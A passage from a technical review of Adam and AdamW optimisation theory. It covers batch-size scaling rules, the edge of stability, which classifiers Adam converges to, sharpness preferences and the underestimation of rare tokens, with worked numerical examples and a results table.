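instead of G = 0. For λ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.02, G is 0.2% of the noise. In effect, AdamW adds a penalty of (λs/2)θ² for each weight. Because s is proportional to 1/√M, doubling the batch size weakens this penalty by 29%. Even a fully converged AdamW run would leave a nonzero training gradient.

If a convergence bound captures how training depends on its settings, the settings that minimise it should work well. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tested this in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, using Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters. For a fixed amount of training data, their bound is lowest when the learning rate grows like the square root of the batch size. They tuned the settings for a language model at 128K tokens per batch, then applied this rule to larger batches. At one million tokens per batch and above, the rule did worse than leaving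 the settings unchanged. On an image dataset, the rule came within 0.006 of the loss from retuning everything.

Their analysis of a noisy quadratic loss suggests a reason, which is that the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size in some directions and in proportion to the batch size in others, depending on the curvature relative to the noise, so no single scaling rule fits all directions. This evidence mainly concerns Muon, but bounds for Adam involve a similar trade-off between slow progress and steps that are too long.

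### Does training reach a critical point?

With noisy gradients and a learning rate that stays above zero, we should not expect the gradient to vanish. Zhang, Li, Sra and Jadbabaie reported in 2022 that the weights of large networks did not settle at points with zero gradient, even though the training loss had stopped falling. This can happen because a small error in a direction of high curvature produces a large gradient but adds little to the loss. If the loss has curvature 1,000 in some direction and the parameters are off by 0.001 there, the gradient has size 1, but the error adds only 0.0005 to the loss.

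*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) replaces the limit point with a distribution over parameters that further training steps leave unchanged. Averages over a training run can settle while the parameters keep moving. There can be infinitely many such distributions, though, and runs from different starting points may have different ones. The paper therefore focuses on the function the network computes rather than the weights, because some statistics of that function can converge in distribution whatever the starting point.

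The final checkpoint is one sample from a fluctuating process. Someone studying the model can find out which of its properties are stable by comparing several late checkpoints, which takes little compute.

### The edge of stability

Instability can keep the gradient from vanishing even without noise. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks with full-batch Adam and found that the runs hovered at the boundary of instability. The stability limit given earlier for gradient descent with momentum, a curvature of 38/γ for β1 = 0.9, applies to Adam after rescaling the curvature by Adam's denominators. Cohen and colleagues call the largest rescaled curvature the preconditioned sharpness. In several image networks, it rose during training to about 38/γ, which is 38,000 for γ = 0.001, and then stayed there. In a fully connected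 network, the result held for values of β2 from 0.9 to 0.999. Similar effects occurred with mini-batches, especially large ones.

The usual proofs do not work at this boundary. For gradient descent without momentum, the descent inequality guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least

γ(1 − Lγ/2)‖∇F‖².

This guarantee is zero at the boundary, L = 2/γ, but training continues to make progress there. Cohen and colleagues note that none of the convergence analyses they cite models this behaviour.

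Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, explain why Adam keeps returning to the boundary of stability. When a run is stable, the gradients shrink and v decays, so Adam divides by a smaller number and takes longer steps, which makes the run less stable. When it is unstable, the parameters overshoot and the gradients grow, which increases v and shortens the steps. Fong and Yang prove versions of this for certain quadratic losses, and for general losses only without momentum.

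On a quadratic loss with a single parameter, they show that Adam with a constant learning rate can alternate forever between two points on opposite sides of the minimum. If ε is negligible, each point is at a distance of

γ(1 − β1)/(2(1 + β1))

from the minimum, which is γ/38 for β1 = 0.9. With γ = 0.001 and curvature 1,000, the gradient switches between about 0.026 and −0.026 forever, while the loss stays only 3.5 · 10⁻⁷ above its minimum. The average of two successive points is exactly the minimiser.

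Fong and Yang observed similar reversals in networks ranging from small fully connected ones to GPT-2 medium. Successive gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, and averaging the parameters over steps gave smoother and often lower loss curves. The last checkpoint of a full-batch run may therefore lie at one end of an oscillation, while parameters near the middle would give a better model.

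Full-batch Adam can keep oscillating after the learning rate is lowered. If γ falls tenfold and the curvature stays the same, Adam returns to the stability boundary once v has fallen a hundredfold, which takes at least 90 steps for β2 = 0.95 and 4,600 for β2 = 0.999. The swings are then ten times smaller, so a learning rate that tends to zero can still lead to convergence, as in the full-batch theorem of Ibragimov and Jentzen. With noisy gradients, v cannot fall far below the noise variance, so a lower learning rate may well move the run away from the boundary.

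Differential equations that describe Adam in the limit of small steps, like those above, leave out this oscillation. Regis and Chewi (2026) include it in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* by tracking the midpoint of two successive parameter vectors and the displacement between them. They write exact update rules for both quantities, then treat time as continuous to turn these rules into differential equations.

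On three networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the model followed the midpoints several orders of magnitude more closely than the usual equations did. However, β1 was 0.8 in one test and at most 0.5 in the others, and the model became less accurate at larger values. The model is an approximation and provides no convergence guarantee. It covers only full-batch training and does not explain why the curvature rises to the boundary.

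### From parameters to outputs

Suppose a theorem did place the final parameters θ close to a known target θ′. To draw a conclusion about the model's output N_θ(x) on an input x, one still needs a sensitivity constant K(x) such that

‖N_θ(x) − N_θ′(x)‖ ≤ K(x) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

This constant can be much larger for new inputs than for the training data. Take the model

N(x) = x + a · max(0, x − 1)

and training inputs between −1 and 1. The parameter a has no effect on any training output, so K(x) = 0 for all of them. At x = 3, however, K(x) = 2, and changing a by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2.

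The same example shows that models with equal training loss can behave differently on new inputs. The model has the same training loss with a = 0 as with a = 100, but at x = 3 it outputs 3 in the first case and 203 in the second. No convergence theorem about the training loss can distinguish the two. Which one a run produces depends on the optimiser and the starting point. Here the hidden unit is dead on the training inputs, so Adam leaves a at its initial value, whereas AdamW shrinks it towards zero.

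### Which classifier does Adam find?

Logistic regression on separable data shows more clearly which solution Adam reaches. The weights w grow without limit, but their direction can converge, and that direction determines how the classifier labels every input. Researchers describe the direction by its margin, which is the lowest score the classifier gives to the correct label on any training example, divided by the size of w. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin under the Euclidean norm.

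Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that full-batch Adam instead maximises the margin for the maximum norm, the largest absolute value of any weight. The theorem assumes ε = 0, β1 ≤ β2 and a suitable learning rate γ_n that tends to zero. Under these conditions, Adam moves most weights at nearly the same speed, as if it used only the signs of the gradients. With γ_n proportional to 1/√n, the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to a constant. For gradient descent, the corresponding rate is only 1/log n.

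For ε > 0, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent with momentum, as it does near a strict minimum, so in theory it approaches the solution with the largest Euclidean margin instead. But when Zhang, Zou and Cao ran Adam for a million steps on 50 random examples with 50 features each, it approached the solution with the largest maximum-norm margin, both with ε = 0 and with ε = 10⁻⁸. They had chosen this dataset from ten because the two solutions differed most on it. For a run of this length, the theorem that assumes an unrealistic ε = 0 gave the better description, because a million steps were too few for the ε > 0 limit to take effect.

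Small batches can change the choice of classifier. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, study Adam with ε = 0 and one example per step, taken in a fixed cyclic order. One of their datasets consists of four examples with the same label:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4).

Within each example, all entries have the same absolute value. In one-example Adam, all four weights therefore have gradients of equal size at each step and equal denominators, so Adam no longer adapts to individual weights. For datasets of this kind, Baek and colleagues prove that one-example Adam tends to the Euclidean solution if the loss tends to zero and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Full-batch Adam still tends to the maximum-norm solution. Their simulations on these four examples agree.

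The Euclidean solution is proportional to (19, 13, 11, 5). A small range of solutions, from (8, 8, 7, 1) to (8, 8, 8, 0), has the largest maximum-norm margin. All of these solutions classify the four examples correctly, and scaling up their weights brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. On the new input (5, −5, −1, 0), the Euclidean solution gives a score of 19 and the others give scores between −8 and −7, so the two kinds of training lead to opposite labels.

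Adam with one example per batch does not always approach the Euclidean solution. On 10 random points with 50 features each, it moved in a third direction, which was closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam's direction was. On another set of four examples, whose entries were 0.1 except for one larger entry each, it tended toward the maximum-norm solution. For general data, Baek and colleagues describe the limit using a margin whose norm depends on the data. Their analysis assumes that the directions of the weights and updates converge, and it applies in the limit β2 → 1. It shows that batch size can affect which solution Adam approaches, but it doesn't cover larger batches or networks with hidden layers, so it doesn't predict what a language model will learn.

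### Flat and sharp regions

Adam's denominator also affects the curvature of the loss where a run ends. Because v adapts, Adam can stay in regions that curve too sharply for gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues found that the ordinary curvature usually kept rising after the run reached the boundary of stability. Many researchers associate flat regions with better performance on new data, but the evidence is mixed. Rescaling a network's weights can also change the usual measures of flatness without changing the network's outputs.

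Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, study how β1, β2 and batch size affect this preference. They approximate Adam by an algorithm without memory and calculate the correction this requires. In full-batch training with small ε, the correction acts like a penalty on ‖∇F‖_1, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, with a strength proportional to

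β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2).

If every parameter can move by up to a small amount r, the loss can rise by about r‖∇F‖_1, so ‖∇F‖_1 measures a kind of sharpness. The expression is −990 for β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, −10 for β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, and 0 when β1 = β2. A negative value pushes the run towards sharper regions.

Mini-batch noise contributes a term of the opposite sign. Its size depends on the noise scale, which is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by ‖∇F‖². With β1 fixed at 0.9, the effect of raising β2 reverses at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. A larger β2 favours flatter regions when batches are much smaller than this and sharper regions when they are much larger. For the much larger batches, Cattaneo and Shigida recommend setting β1 = β2.

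They trained a small transformer on the WikiText-2 dataset until it overfitted, and recorded the best validation result of each run. With small batches, a larger β2 mostly helped, but this gradually reversed as the batches grew. When they trained a 280-million-parameter model on about 25 billion tokens, the trends with β2 also reversed between a small and a large batch size.

These experiments support the predicted direction, but the theory is too rough to give exact settings. It replaces each parameter's noise ratio with a single average and drops several terms. It also relies on small steps, and Regis and Chewi point out that analyses of this type don't cover the oscillations at the edge of stability. Because the noise scale grows as the gradient shrinks, a batch that counts as large early in training may count as small later.

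### Rare tokens

The effects on flatness are indirect, but Adam's offset can also appear directly in a language model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, considers the output bias of a single rare token, a parameter that raises or lowers the token's predicted probability p. In batches without the token, the bias's gradient is p, which pushes the probability down slightly. When the token appears, a much larger gradient pushes it up. This noise is asymmetric, so the symmetry theorem gives reason to expect an offset.

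Suppose the token appears once every N batches, and let κ = N(1 − β2), the gap between appearances measured in units of the memory of v. As in the example of Reddi and colleagues, v jumps with the rare large gradient and then decays, so the small downward pushes get stronger. After a fraction r of the gap, 1/√v has grown by a factor of about e^(κr/2), which averages (2/κ)(e^(κ/2) − 1) over the gap. For the pushes to balance, p must be lower than the token's true frequency q by the same factor:

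p/q ≈ κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

Kar proves this for RMSprop with ε = 0 in the limit of long gaps, assuming that p hardly changes between appearances. The ratio is 0.77 for κ = 1, 0.22 for κ = 5 and 0.03 for κ = 10. The learning rate cancels out, so lowering it does not help. For small κ, the shortfall is about κ/4. Since κ = (1 − β2)/(qM), where M is measured in tokens, the shortfall is then proportional to (1 − β2)/M, like the first term in the error bound of Dereich and colleagues.

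To test the effect in a complete model, Kar generated text from a known random process with 2,048 tokens and trained a small network on 520,000 pairs of successive tokens. The batch size was 256, and each run took 20,000 steps. The table shows typical results for tokens that appear less than once in 20 batches on average. The last column covers all tokens and gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's predictions, which is zero for a perfect match.

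| Optimiser | β2 | Predicted probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency | Divergence from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | none | 0.80 | 0.094 |
| Adam | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.228 |
| Adam | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.159 |
| AdamW | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.183 |
| AMSGrad | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.124 |

With β2 = 0.95, Adam gave rare tokens about a fifteenth of the probability they should have had, while the theory predicted about a fifth. Random gaps seem to explain at least part of the difference, because in Kar's simpler tests they produced a much larger bias than regular gaps when κ was large. SGD has no such bias in theory, so its value of 0.80 probably reflects incomplete training and indicates how precise the measurement is.

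Raising β2 to 0.999 nearly removed the bias but closed only about half of the gap to SGD in the last column, so some of Adam's worse fit must have another cause. Kar does not separate the contribution of rare tokens from the rest.

Kar's experiments are small and synthetic, and Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models. Large batches should mostly prevent it. At β2 = 0.95 and two million tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 40 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch, as might happen in fine-tuning, the threshold rises to about one in 82,000, and Kar expects that a substantial part of the vocabulary could be affected. If a fine-tuned model gives rare words unusually low probabilities, the optimiser's settings are therefore a possible cause, along with the training data.
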